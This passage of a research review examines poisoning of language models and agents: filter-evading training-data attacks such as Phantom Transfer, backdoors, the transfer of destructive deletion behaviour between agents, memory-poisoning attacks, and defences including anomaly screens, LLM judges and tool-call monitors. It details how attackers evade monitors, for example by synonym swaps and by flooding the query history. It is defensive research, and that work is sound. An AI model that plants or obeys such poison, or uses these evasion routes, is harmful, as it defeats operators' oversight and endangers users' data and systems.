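*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of data filters. Its attack builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. In one of their experiments, a language model with a preference for owls generated strings of numbers that made no reference to owls, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, which seemed to limit its usefulness to an attacker.

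Draganov and colleagues used answers to ordinary questions instead of numbers. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it answer tens of thousands of everyday requests as briefly as possible. They then discarded every answer that mentioned the target or in which a language-model judge detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like training data for concise writing. Models trained on them still named the target when asked for their favourite country or president, even when the teacher came from a different model family.

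They tested 11 data-level defences, including a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. Some defences had unrealistic advantages. An "oracle" word-frequency filter compared the poisoned data with a clean version of the same dataset, and an oracle judge was given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked. The table gives the results for poison written by Google's Gemma 3 model, averaged over four targets and four student models. After training on clean data, the average attack success rate was 0.25%.

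| Defence | Poison detected | Average attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | not applicable | 56% |
| Word frequency | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Language-model judge | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer | not applicable | 36% |

No filter detected more than 6% of the poison, and random deletion removed more of it than any filter did. The filters were also no more selective than chance. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a higher rate than on any of the poisoned ones. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped most, but the attack still succeeded more than a third of the time.

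These filters work well against other attacks, so general weakness doesn't explain their failure against Phantom Transfer. When the poison contained an unusual trigger word, both basic filters caught all of it. The oracle judge also caught two datasets that used individually harmless facts to give a model a hidden persona or preference, while the word-frequency filter caught only one of them.

The oracle judge scored low partly because Draganov and colleagues had already screened the poison with the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, and discarded everything it flagged as suspicious. An attacker who can query the filter can do the same, and queries also helped the attackers most in the experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues. More importantly, the poison that passed Draganov and colleagues' screening still changed the models' preferences, so the effect came from something the judge was not checking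 for.

Four other defences represented each example as an embedding and looked for outliers or unusual groups. After filtering, the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini was still between 30% and 82%. These defences are the study's closest counterparts to an anomaly screen, but nearly all the experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned, so there was no unusual minority to find. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a few hundred poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones.

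The remaining defence was a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean data and of poison for each of the four targets. It chose the correct class out of five about 40% of the time, against 20% by chance, so the text contained some evidence of its origin. Keeping only the examples it labelled clean reduced the attack success rate for Stalin from 65% to zero, but the attack still succeeded 34% of the time for Catholicism, 56% for Reagan and 36% for the United Kingdom. A real defender would not have thousands of labelled examples of the attack or know its possible targets.

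Phantom Transfer comes much closer than Malice in Agentland to showing that poison can be indistinguishable from clean data in principle, at least for a filter that judges each example separately. In one poisoned example, the prompt asks for the capital of Spain and the answer is "Madrid". A clean model would give the same answer, so a filter could not determine from that example alone which dataset it came from. Poisoned answers to open-ended requests, which gave the teacher more freedom, changed a model's preferences in over half of the tests, compared with under 20% for an equal number of more constrained answers. This is a further reason to store only short, structured records, though Draganov and colleagues did not test that as a defence.

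They also planted a backdoor that made a model favour Catholicism only when the prompt referred to Reagan. In this experiment, half of the 50,000 examples were clean, and the backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

The attack changed the preferences that models expressed, but the team did not test whether it could teach a model to perform a particular harmful act, and none of the data were agent trajectories. Success also depended on the target. In a trial with 30 public figures, the largest student named five of them at least 40 percentage points more often after poisoning, but for half of the 30 the increase was four points or less.

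### The same effect in agent trajectories

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether one agent's destructive behavior could pass to another through filtered trajectories. They trained a teacher agent to delete things when it could have archived or flagged them, then had it perform tasks that required no deletion. They removed every trajectory that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, and trained a student on the rest. On ambiguous tasks in a simulated environment, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 34% of episodes, compared with 6% for the original model. The training format might explain part of that increase, but a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format irreversibly destroyed something in only 11% of episodes.

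A language-model auditor that looked for any hint of disposal removed just one of the 1,200 trajectories that had passed the word filter. But a simple classifier that only counted words separated the biased teacher's trajectories from the original model's perfectly, because the teacher wrote much shorter plans. An anomaly screen that used the original model as its baseline could easily have flagged the whole collection. It would also have flagged the output of harmless teachers trained in the same format, whose plans were just as short. Classifiers could still distinguish the biased teacher's trajectories from those of one harmless teacher fairly well by phrasing.

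The word filter's rejection rates also gave a clue that individual trajectories would not. The filter removed 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's output in three separate runs, but less than 1% of the output from harmless teachers. An operator who sees a filter reject that much of one source's output has good reason to discard the rest.

The effect varied greatly with the random choices made in training. In a simpler test where students only stated what they would do, they chose a destructive action first in 9%, 38% and 60% of trials. The behaviour did not transfer at all when the teacher took destructive actions only after a trigger, but Dang and colleagues caution that this teacher had learned its behaviour less strongly.

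Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student share a base model, as they do when an agent trains on its own trajectories. If a poisoned memory entry biases an agent for a week before the operator deletes it, trajectories from that week might pass the bias on through later training, even if none of them mentions the entry. None of these experiments tested that sequence, but in Phantom Transfer the teacher's bias came from an instruction in its context, much as an agent's bias would come from a memory entry.

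### Harm that no single example contains

Many filters are pointwise: they judge each example separately. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that such filters can miss. The attacker fine-tunes a model through a company's online service to obtain forbidden information. Each training example is a harmless request with an answer that the original model might well have given. The model learns to convey something else only from the pattern of answers across the whole training set.

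Davies and colleagues' attack got past OpenAI's checks and the team's own stricter monitors, which had caught earlier attacks that used ciphers or hidden messages. They conclude that pointwise monitors alone can't stop such attacks. Their argument assumes that the service allows harmless requests containing harmful text and that the model has several natural ways to answer. Anomaly screens have the same weakness because each poisoned example is normal on its own.

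Draganov and colleagues later rebuilt two versions of this attack with harmless questions, and their oracle judge caught all 1,035 examples of each without a false alarm. This does not refute Davies and colleagues, because the judge knew the hidden code. The clean examples were also ordinary multiple-choice questions in a different format, so the judge could have succeeded by recognising the format of the requests. A harder test would have mixed the encoded answers with honest answers to the same kind of request.

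### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Whether a filter that removes most of the poison is good enough depends on how much poison the attack requires. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of the dataset's size, collecting more clean data does not protect the model. If the attack depends on the poisoned share of the data, an operator can weaken it by adding data from trusted sources.

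Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depended mostly on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, using over 20 times more clean data for the largest than for the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. They did not test whether a filter could remove the poison, and documents that end in gibberish should be fairly easy to find.

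Draganov and colleagues found that Phantom Transfer's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Boisvert and colleagues' results don't show which matters for agents, because they kept the amount of clean data roughly fixed, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together.

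Triggers may explain part of the disagreement. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't counteract what a model learns to do when the trigger appears, whereas neutral answers do counteract a general preference for Catholicism. But this explanation is incomplete, since earlier work on training with human preference ratings found that a triggered backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

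Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 number lists written by a teacher model that had been instructed to answer in German. Each request for a list contained the same first name. The trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the teacher model wrote without the German instruction, in response to requests with other names or no name. With the added lists, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the original name appeared and never otherwise.

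With poisoned data alone, the model cannot tell whether German goes with the name or with the number task. The clean lists show that the task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the teacher's behaviour that the student shows is

L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)]

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The team's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. If q = 1, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76. If a filter then removed 70% of the poisoned examples, L would fall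 only to 0.50. Lowering it to about 0.06 would require removing 98%.

The formula is a rough guide that doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison can work without clean data, or why the effect weakens when poison becomes extremely rare. The language-model experiments used two small models and poison that the team constructed. In the German experiment, the backdoor required about 500 poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data, so removing enough poison would still have prevented it.

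These results suggest that a spare model trained only on a suspicious batch might behave perfectly even if the same batch would plant a backdoor when mixed with the rest of the data. A more reliable test would compare models trained on the full mixture with and without the batch. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data. They did not test this, but removing the trigger from their own data eliminated the effect.

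If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the attacker can also make up for a filter by submitting more. With a filter that catches 69.3% of the poison, the attacker would need to submit about 3.3 times as many examples to leave the same number in the training set. This may be easy for someone who controls a popular web page but hard for a customer whose account attracts attention.

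### Catching the backdoor after training

A poisoned agent can perform better after fine-tuning. In the environment-poisoning experiments, fine-tuning raised the task success rate from 23% to 44% in the shop and from 0.6% to 16% on the websites. The poisoned trajectories also demonstrated useful work, so an operator could mistake the agent for a successful upgrade. When Boisvert and colleagues gave the attacker a different goal, sending the agent to another website, task success was only 5%, and an attack that interferes with the work in this way is easier to notice.

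Further training did not remove the backdoor either. Three rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded a poisoned shop agent only for completing tasks raised its task success from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent was never penalized for responding to it. Fine-tuning a backdoored base model on clean data also left attack success rates above 90%.

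Deliberately trying to displace the backdoor worked better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments in which a defender trained a backdoored agent to respond harmlessly to the defender's own trigger. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and then making the agent unlearn the new response removed nearly all the others. When an agent contained several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%.

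Draganov and colleagues tried to detect their attack by auditing the trained models. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a judge reviews the conversation, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Asking a model about its loyalties and favourite things was more effective. In every test, a judge flagged the models trained to favour Reagan as suspicious, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. It usually could not identify Reagan as the target.

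Direct questions were much less effective on models that favoured Catholicism only after a mention of Reagan. The judge flagged GPT-4.1 in 20% of tests, GPT-4.1 Mini in 10%, Gemma 3 in 80% and OLMo 2 in none, while it flagged the clean model in 10%. Even when the judge flagged a model, it never identified the backdoor.

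## Can filters find poisoned entries in an agent's memory?

An operator can delete a poisoned memory entry, but has to find it first among thousands of notes in the agent's own words.

### How an entry comes to do harm

An entry does harm only if the agent writes it, later retrieves it and then acts on it, so the chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

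Many systems summarise a conversation or extract facts from it before storing anything. The harmful part then has to survive the rewriting too, which lowers the first factor.

Dash and colleagues measured this chain on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and 2,997 benign cases. After each attack, they checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction. They then made a related request in a new session and checked whether the response reflected the instruction. In the table, "used later" is the share of stored entries that affected the response.

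| What the outside text does | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the agent to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Ties the order to an ordinary reply from the user | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeats a claim so that a summary keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| States a false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Gives a false record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
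| Adds a step to a task that becomes a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same language model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more readily and loads its stored memory into every new session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model initiates a search, so much of the poison it stores never reaches a later task. For email, chat and web pages, the benchmark supplied the harmful text directly, labeled as outside data, so the rates may differ when an agent fetches such material itself.

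### What rewriting does to poison

AgentPoison (2024), an early attack, assumed an attacker who could write directly to the agent's database. The attacker searched for a trigger that would move any query containing it close to the poisoned entries in embedding space. MINJA (2025) removed the need for write access. Its attacker was an ordinary user who, through conversation alone, led the agent to record faulty reasoning that it would later reuse.

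In *MEMSAD*'s tests with 1,000 benign entries, the agent retrieved AgentPoison's poisoned entries for every query that contained the trigger, but it retrieved MINJA's for only 14% of the targeted queries. Even so, if each targeted query had an independent 14% chance of retrieving a poisoned entry, the agent would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.86²⁰) of retrieving one at least once in 20 such queries.

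In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on three memory systems that use a language model to extract and rewrite what they store. They also designed a new attack for such systems. Each test placed one poisoned entry among 2,000 benign ones. The table gives the range of attack success rates for a personal, a medical and a financial agent.

| Attack | Text stored as written | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
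|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

When a memory system rewrites entries, it can break AgentPoison by dropping the trigger as noise, storing it separately from the harmful claim, or rewording it so that later queries no longer match. MINJA relies on a chain of reasoning, which the system may cut short or split up. Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by using a trigger that resembles a proper name, which summaries usually copy exactly, and a sentence in which the harmful claim depends on that name. Their attack still succeeded 77–89% of the time when another model paraphrased every entry before storage and every query before retrieval.

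Rewriting material before saving it protects against poison that depends on exact wording, but much less against poison whose meaning is harmful. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent false or misleading claims to five memory agents by email and calendar invitation. On average, the agents stored about 98% of these claims. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform material before saving it, sometimes lost the harmful part.

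The model that decides what to store can also act as a filter. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from memories that a separate system had written, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes, where the same model also chose what to remember, the rate was 12%. But the attack succeeded between 71% and 100% of the time against the six other models tested in Hermes.

### From storage to action

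*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks poisoning over longer sequences of tasks. Its benchmark has 155 sequences covering office work, travel, banking and team chat. The attacker acts only once, adding one harmful text to a single tool result. Each cell in the table gives the result for a simple version of the poison, then for a version that a language model revised using feedback from trial runs. These figures come from 93 sequences that each stayed within one kind of work.

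| Memory system | Poison stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

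Four of the systems stored nearly all the poison, so most of the variation between them arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, keeps full records of past sessions but retrieves short facts about how things are related. In one banking sequence, it stored the poison word for word, but the facts it retrieved left out the harmful part. For A-Mem and Letta, revising the poison had little effect on storage or retrieval and mainly made the agent more likely to obey it.

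The poison also spread to new entries. An agent that acts on a poisoned note may record what it did, and the new record contains the instruction too. With the revised poison, 63% of A-Mem's harmful retrievals included at least one entry that had picked up the poison in a later session. An operator who deletes only the original entry would leave these copies in place.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held many harmless entries. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues loaded each system with about 48 earlier conversations before a sequence of mixed tasks. The poison then affected at most 5% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. But in Memora, it still affected at least one task in 45% of the sequences. Yang and colleagues did not test any defences.

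### Filters that read the text

An operator can ask a language model whether a new entry looks like an attack. *MEMSAD* reports that GPT-4o-mini, used this way, flagged all 20 poisoned entries and none of the 50 benign ones for each of three attacks. But the test was easy, because the poison contained blunt commands, such as orders to ignore safety checks.

Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two styles, as an order and as a polite statement or request. They asked a ChatGPT model to look for injected instructions, and it flagged 85% of the orders but only 6% of the polite versions. Both styles could change what the agents did, so the perfect score probably reflects the wording of the test poison more than the filter's ability to recognise harm.

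The best of four filters that Dash and colleagues tested showed a smaller gap. It caught 84% of strong-signal attacks, which contain explicit markers, and 42.5% of weak-signal attacks, which read like ordinary facts or records, while flagging 1% of benign cases. They describe weak-signal poison as indistinguishable from legitimate content. But by the overlap bound, a filter can achieve those rates only if the total variation distance between weak-signal and benign cases is at least 0.41, so the two did differ in this benchmark. That difference might not exist elsewhere, because a language model wrote the attacks from templates and may have left recognisable phrasing.

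Torres and colleagues had more success when they judged entries by their possible effects. Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model score each entry on a checklist that includes whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and how trustworthy its source is. With three of the four models, the strictest version admitted an average of 15% of the politely worded poison. With the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, it admitted 77%. Without a defence, the overall attack success rate was about 60% across all models. With a second check at retrieval, it fell below 12% on average for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. The agents remained almost as useful as before. None of the attackers knew about AM-Sentry, so the results don't show how it would handle poison written to satisfy the checklist.

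### Screens that look for unusual entries

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the attack of the same name, compares an anomaly screen with other defences. It contains 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the first, a single entry is openly harmful, such as a false address for a company's software service. In the second, the attacker spreads the harm over several entries that each look innocent. In the third, an entry matters only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. The table gives average attack success rates for ten language models.

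| Defence | One harmful entry | Several entries combined | Particular situation | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Anomaly screen for novelty | 41% | 20% | 54% | 43% |
| Check for consistency | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Language-model judge | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Source weighting, consistency check and anomaly screen | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

The anomaly screen did worst on single harmful entries, which the consistency check nearly eliminated. A false change of address is probably no more novel than a true one, so novelty does little to help the screen tell them apart. The false address may contradict something the agent already knows, which the consistency check can detect. An honest change of address also contradicts the old one, so a shop whose suppliers often move would get less protection from this check, or more false alarms.

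The anomaly screen did much better when the attacker spread the harm over several entries. This may be because the agent has to retrieve the pieces together, so removing any one can break the attack. All the defences that check entries before storage have difficulty with harm that appears only in combination or in a particular situation. As Gao and colleagues point out, such entries may look harmless when the agent writes them. The cases were fixed in advance, so none of the attacks adapted to a defence.

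Another simple anomaly screen uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Wang and colleagues discarded every entry whose perplexity exceeded a threshold. With a loose threshold, their attack succeeded 88% of the time. The strictest threshold cut this to 40%, but the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 86% to 71% because the screen also discarded useful entries with unusual wording. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, a standard perplexity filter lowered the attack success rate only from 63% to 59%, while accuracy on clean tasks fell from 94% to 61%. A version they adapted to memory entries lowered the attack success rate to 30% and kept accuracy at 93%.

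### Scoring entries by their closeness to past queries

*MEMSAD*'s screen scores each entry by its highest cosine similarity to any query in a list of recent queries. It rejects a new entry that scores above μ + κσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of benign entries' scores. The main experiments used 50 benign entries to calculate them.

Retrieval ranks entries by the same similarity, and the paper proves that an attacker cannot lower the detector's score by small continuous changes without also making the entry harder to retrieve. The same holds for any detector whose score always rises with this similarity. If a detector's score sometimes falls as similarity rises, an attacker can follow a continuous path to an embedding that ranks higher in retrieval and gets a lower score from the detector.

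In the first section's invented example, μ is 0.50, σ is 0.08 and κ is 2, so the threshold is 0.66. If all embeddings have the same length, as in the proof, cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them. A poisoned entry at 40° from a customer's query has a similarity of 0.77, so the screen rejects it. If the attacker moves the entry to 50° from the query, its score falls to 0.64 and it passes, but its similarity to the query falls by the same amount.

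Whether this protects the agent depends on the benign entries that compete with the poison. Suppose the agent retrieves five entries per query. If the fifth-closest benign entry has a similarity of 0.70, the poison at 0.64 no longer makes the list. If the fifth-closest has a similarity of 0.60, the agent still retrieves the poison. An attack can therefore succeed if the poison fits into this range:

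similarity of the fifth-closest benign entry < similarity of the poison ≤ μ + κσ

The theorem does not guarantee that the range is empty. Suppose the store has 1,000 benign entries, the list has 20 past queries, and the benign scores follow a bell curve. About 23 benign entries would score above the threshold, or roughly one per query if each is close to only one query and they are spread evenly across the queries. For a typical query, the attacker would have a wide range of usable scores just below the threshold. To empty that range, the operator would have to lower the threshold until about five benign entries per query exceeded it. The screen would then reject about 100 of every 1,000 similar benign entries, including those most relevant to what customers ask.

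*MEMSAD*'s certified guarantee does not eliminate the range either. It applies only when a poisoned entry exceeds the closest benign reference entry by κσ plus an allowance for calibration error, a total of at least 0.16 in the example. An attacker who only needs a place among the top five has no reason to exceed it by that much.

### When the query list is unreliable

The guarantee applies only if the list of past queries has not been manipulated and includes the target query, and the target query is not an outlier. A shop's customers write the queries, so an attacker can add to the list. If it holds the 20 most recent queries, someone who asks 20 questions about delivery can push out every question about lids. A poisoned note about lids may then look far from anything customers want to know. According to the paper, a user who manipulates the query history voids the guarantee.

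A secret trigger causes a similar problem without any manipulation. AgentPoison's entries had a similarity of about 0.78 to queries containing the trigger, but about 0.45 to the same queries without it. The screen detected none of these entries when its list contained only ordinary queries. It detected all of them when the list contained queries with the trigger, but an operator who already knew the trigger could search for it without the screen.

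The list also needs updating as people's questions change. A longer list gives a more stable threshold, but its older queries may no longer represent current ones. *MEMSAD* calculates that the best length is proportional to (σ/Δ)^(2/3), where Δ is the drift per step. This assumes slow drift, but a product launch can change what a shop's customers ask overnight.

### The synonym gap

An attacker who edits text replaces whole words, which the theorem about continuous changes does not cover. *MEMSAD* tested an attacker who knew μ, σ and κ and swapped words for synonyms until the score fell below the threshold. About four or five swaps per entry were enough to evade the screen in 80% to 100% of cases, with no measurable loss of retrieval. The paper also proves that finding the best set of word changes is computationally intractable in the worst case, but this offered little protection because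 a simple search found changes that worked.

The paper attributes the gap to the difference between continuous changes and jumps from word to word. Judging by its numbers, there may be a simpler explanation. The swaps lowered similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, so many of the entries that got past the filter were probably just above the threshold to begin with. The small drop put them below the threshold but still above the best benign entries, so the agent retrieved the same entries as before. A continuous change of the same size could have had the same effect.

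The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's results conflict. In one table, 80% of MINJA's entries evaded the screen after the swaps, but in another, the screen still caught 80% of them. An extended version of the screen, which also checks for unusual combinations of letters, caught 40% of the entries with swapped words from a third attack, InjecMEM, whereas the original screen caught none. The extension made no difference for MINJA.

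### Where the perfect scores came from

*MEMSAD* reports that a combination of filters caught every poisoned entry in its main experiments, with no false alarms. The closeness screen contributed little to this result. Used alone with a list of ordinary queries, it caught none of AgentPoison's entries, 40% of MINJA's and 20% of InjecMEM's. These percentages are rough because the tests used only 5, 10 and 15 poisoned entries.

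The combination also included a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the operator adds to the wording of legitimate entries. Like the signed entries that some other defences use, it identifies approved entries without judging their content. In the simulation, the watermark alone caught all the poison. According to the paper, it fails if the agent stores entries automatically, outside the operator's control, and MINJA relies on this kind of storage. Without the watermark, the combination would have had only the closeness screen and a comparison with 16 fixed queries. The comparison caught 7% of MINJA's entries, and the two together could have caught at most 47%.

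The absence of false alarms is also doubtful. In a separate test with the same κ, false-positive rates were 9% and 14% when the past queries matched the agent's field. The rate rose to 37% when only half matched and to more than 95% when none did. Unrelated queries give benign entries low scores during calibration, so the threshold is set too low for real use.

Most of the benign entries in these experiments were synthetic, such as reminders, preferences and settings. A shop's most useful notes answer common questions directly, so they would get some of the highest scores. In another experiment, *MEMSAD* used a store that included 82 factual passages related to the 50 test questions, which is closer to the shop's situation, but it reports no false-positive rate for that store.

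Conventional anomaly screens, which look for entries far from the benign ones, were no better in *MEMSAD*'s comparison. One screen measured each entry's distance from the centre of the benign entries, adjusted for their spread. It flagged every poisoned entry but also 96% of benign ones, because the memories covered so many subjects that distance from the centre did little to separate the two.

Wang and colleagues' attack uses a trigger optimised to pull any text that contains it into a tight cluster, away from benign entries, so that ordinary queries don't retrieve the poison by accident. A screen that looks for isolated clusters might find these entries, whereas *MEMSAD*'s screen would probably give them low scores unless its list included queries with the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested neither kind of screen. But the agent retrieved a single poisoned entry among 7,000 benign ones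 for more than 95% of queries with the trigger, so an attacker doesn't need to plant enough entries to form a cluster.

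## What can a log of tool calls reveal about poisoning?

If a screen misses a poisoned memory entry, the operator may still detect it when the agent acts on it, because acting usually leaves a trace of tool calls. A monitor can check the order of these calls much as stide checked windows of system calls, without access to the model or the memory. If the monitor reads only the tools' names, it isn't exposed to the attacker's text, so hidden instructions can't manipulate it as they manipulated the guardrail models.

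In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Jun Wen Leong tested what a monitor can learn when it sees only the names and timing of an agent's tool calls. The basic attack planted a rule in the agent's memory to route outgoing email to an attacker's address. In a later session, the agent looked up the rule and then sent the email.

The simplest detector flags any session in which the agent looks something up in memory before sending an email. Leong applied it to 2,520 sessions in which nine open-weight models faced this attack. It flagged 1,879 of the 1,919 sessions in which the attack succeeded, and 40 of the 601 in which it failed. A machine-learning classifier with 19 features did slightly better, but the sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of those features, and a lookup table of the combinations did just as well as the classifier.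 Every session was part of an attack, so these results don't show how often the detector would flag ordinary work.

### When the log must contain a retrieval

Leong uses the term "retrieval observability" to describe whether an agent's use of memory appears as a logged tool call. A tool log can record OpenClaw's memory searches, but it shows no call when Hermes loads its notes automatically.

Suppose that only the memory contains the attacker's address, and that the agent can read the memory only through a logged tool. The log will then show a retrieval before the agent sends anything to that address. This is guaranteed only if every path from the stored text to the harmful act passes through a logged retrieval. When one defence removed the memory-lookup tool, for example, the model QwQ-32B got the address through document retrieval instead. All 40 of its attacks succeeded, and the classifier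 missed 31 of them.

A retrieval preceded the harmful act in all 289 eligible successes where the memory tool was the only route. These successes came from eight sets of trials covering four models, two ways of searching memory, and two ways of leaking data (email and document sharing). Leong says the need for a retrieval is nearly a matter of logic under these conditions, so the 289 cases mainly confirm that the test environments had no hidden route. Prompts in several of the experiments also encouraged retrieval by telling the agents to check their memory.

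The individual sets of trials were too small to meet the standard that Leong had set in advance, which was to rule out an exception rate above 10% with 95% confidence. Many trials repeated nearly the same scenario, so the calculation counts distinct scenarios. With no exceptions in n scenarios, the upper limit on the exception rate is about

3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

A set of trials needs 35 scenarios to bring this limit down to 10%. The largest set had 33, which gives a limit of 10.4%, and the smallest had seven, which gives 35.4%. Combining two of the sets would just meet the 10% standard, but Leong does not count that result because the plan had specified a separate test for each set.

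### When the framework supplies the memory

The signature disappears if the software around the model finds relevant notes and inserts them into the prompt. In Leong's tests with GPT-4.1, 39 of 60 attacks succeeded when the agent used a memory tool, and the classifier flagged all 39. When the software inserted the notes, 57 of 60 succeeded and the classifier flagged none.

That second result follows from the design, because the agent in those trials had no memory tool. It shows that attacks can work without leaving the signature, but not how often attackers would encounter such a system. A reconstruction of MINJA showed the same contrast. In all 80 successful attacks where the agent searched for past cases itself, its tool calls returned the poison before the harmful act. This happened in none of the 141 successful attacks where the framework supplied the cases. The second group covered only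 nine distinct scenarios, one short of the required minimum, so Leong treats the comparison as suggestive.

Leong first thought that some retrievals were missing because the agent chose not to look up a rule already in its context, but a later experiment refuted this. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the rule in its context throughout, and it still looked the rule up in all 108 sessions in which its memory also contained it. When its memory did not contain the rule, the agent still listed what was stored but had no planted rule to retrieve. GPT-4.1 behaved the same way. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's habit of checking its memory to restore the signature, because the check won't find a planted rule if the poison arrived by another route.

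A log that doesn't show the retrieval may still contain evidence of poisoning. The classifier flagged some of the MINJA sessions because of other features, such as drafting an email and then sending it. The log may also show the agent writing the poison to memory. The agent had saved a note before sending the email in 24 of the 28 successful attacks that left no retrieval in the log. When Leong repeated the experiment and recorded what the agent saved, the note contained the attacker's payload in all 37 cases. But agents also saved something before sending an email in 22 of 33 harmless sessions. When the framework handled both writing to and reading from memory, the log showed neither a save nor a retrieval before the email in any of 53 successful attacks.

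### Why the signature fails as an alarm

Sending a harmless email can involve the same tool calls as a leak. To find out how often this causes false alarms, Leong ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The agents had up to five ordinary facts in memory, such as meeting times, and had to email a status update to their team. The false-positive rate was 24.7% when the instructions left it to the agent whether to consult its memory, and 57.6% when they required it. The classifier flagged only the sessions in which a lookup preceded an email, and it flagged all of them.

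These rates are lower than a working agent would produce, because a quarter of the sessions began with an empty memory and none of those caused a false alarm. In sessions where the agent had something to recall, the rates are about 33% and 77%.

Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually consulted their memory before sending the email and had false-positive rates of 76% to 100%. Others, including GPT-4.1, sent it without checking memory and had a rate of zero. But this behavior also depended on the search tool. When GPT-4.1 could search memory by meaning instead of by exact name, it searched before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. An operator who improved the search tool could therefore cause a monitor that had raised no false alarms to raise them in most harmless sessions.

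At a base rate of 1%, only 3.85% of alarms (about one in 26) would be real in the most favourable case, which has a true-positive rate of 98% and the lower false-positive rate of 24.7%. At the higher false-positive rate, 1.7% of alarms would be real.

The underlying problem is that a retrieval is a precondition of this attack but not evidence of malice. Every fraudulent refund at a shop may begin with an order lookup, but so does every honest one. How much a signal says about an attack depends on

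true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate

which is the factor by which the signal multiplies the odds that a session is an attack. Here it is about 4 at the lower false-positive rate and 1.7 at the higher one. For an agent that always consults its memory before writing to anyone, the factor is 1 and the signal says nothing.

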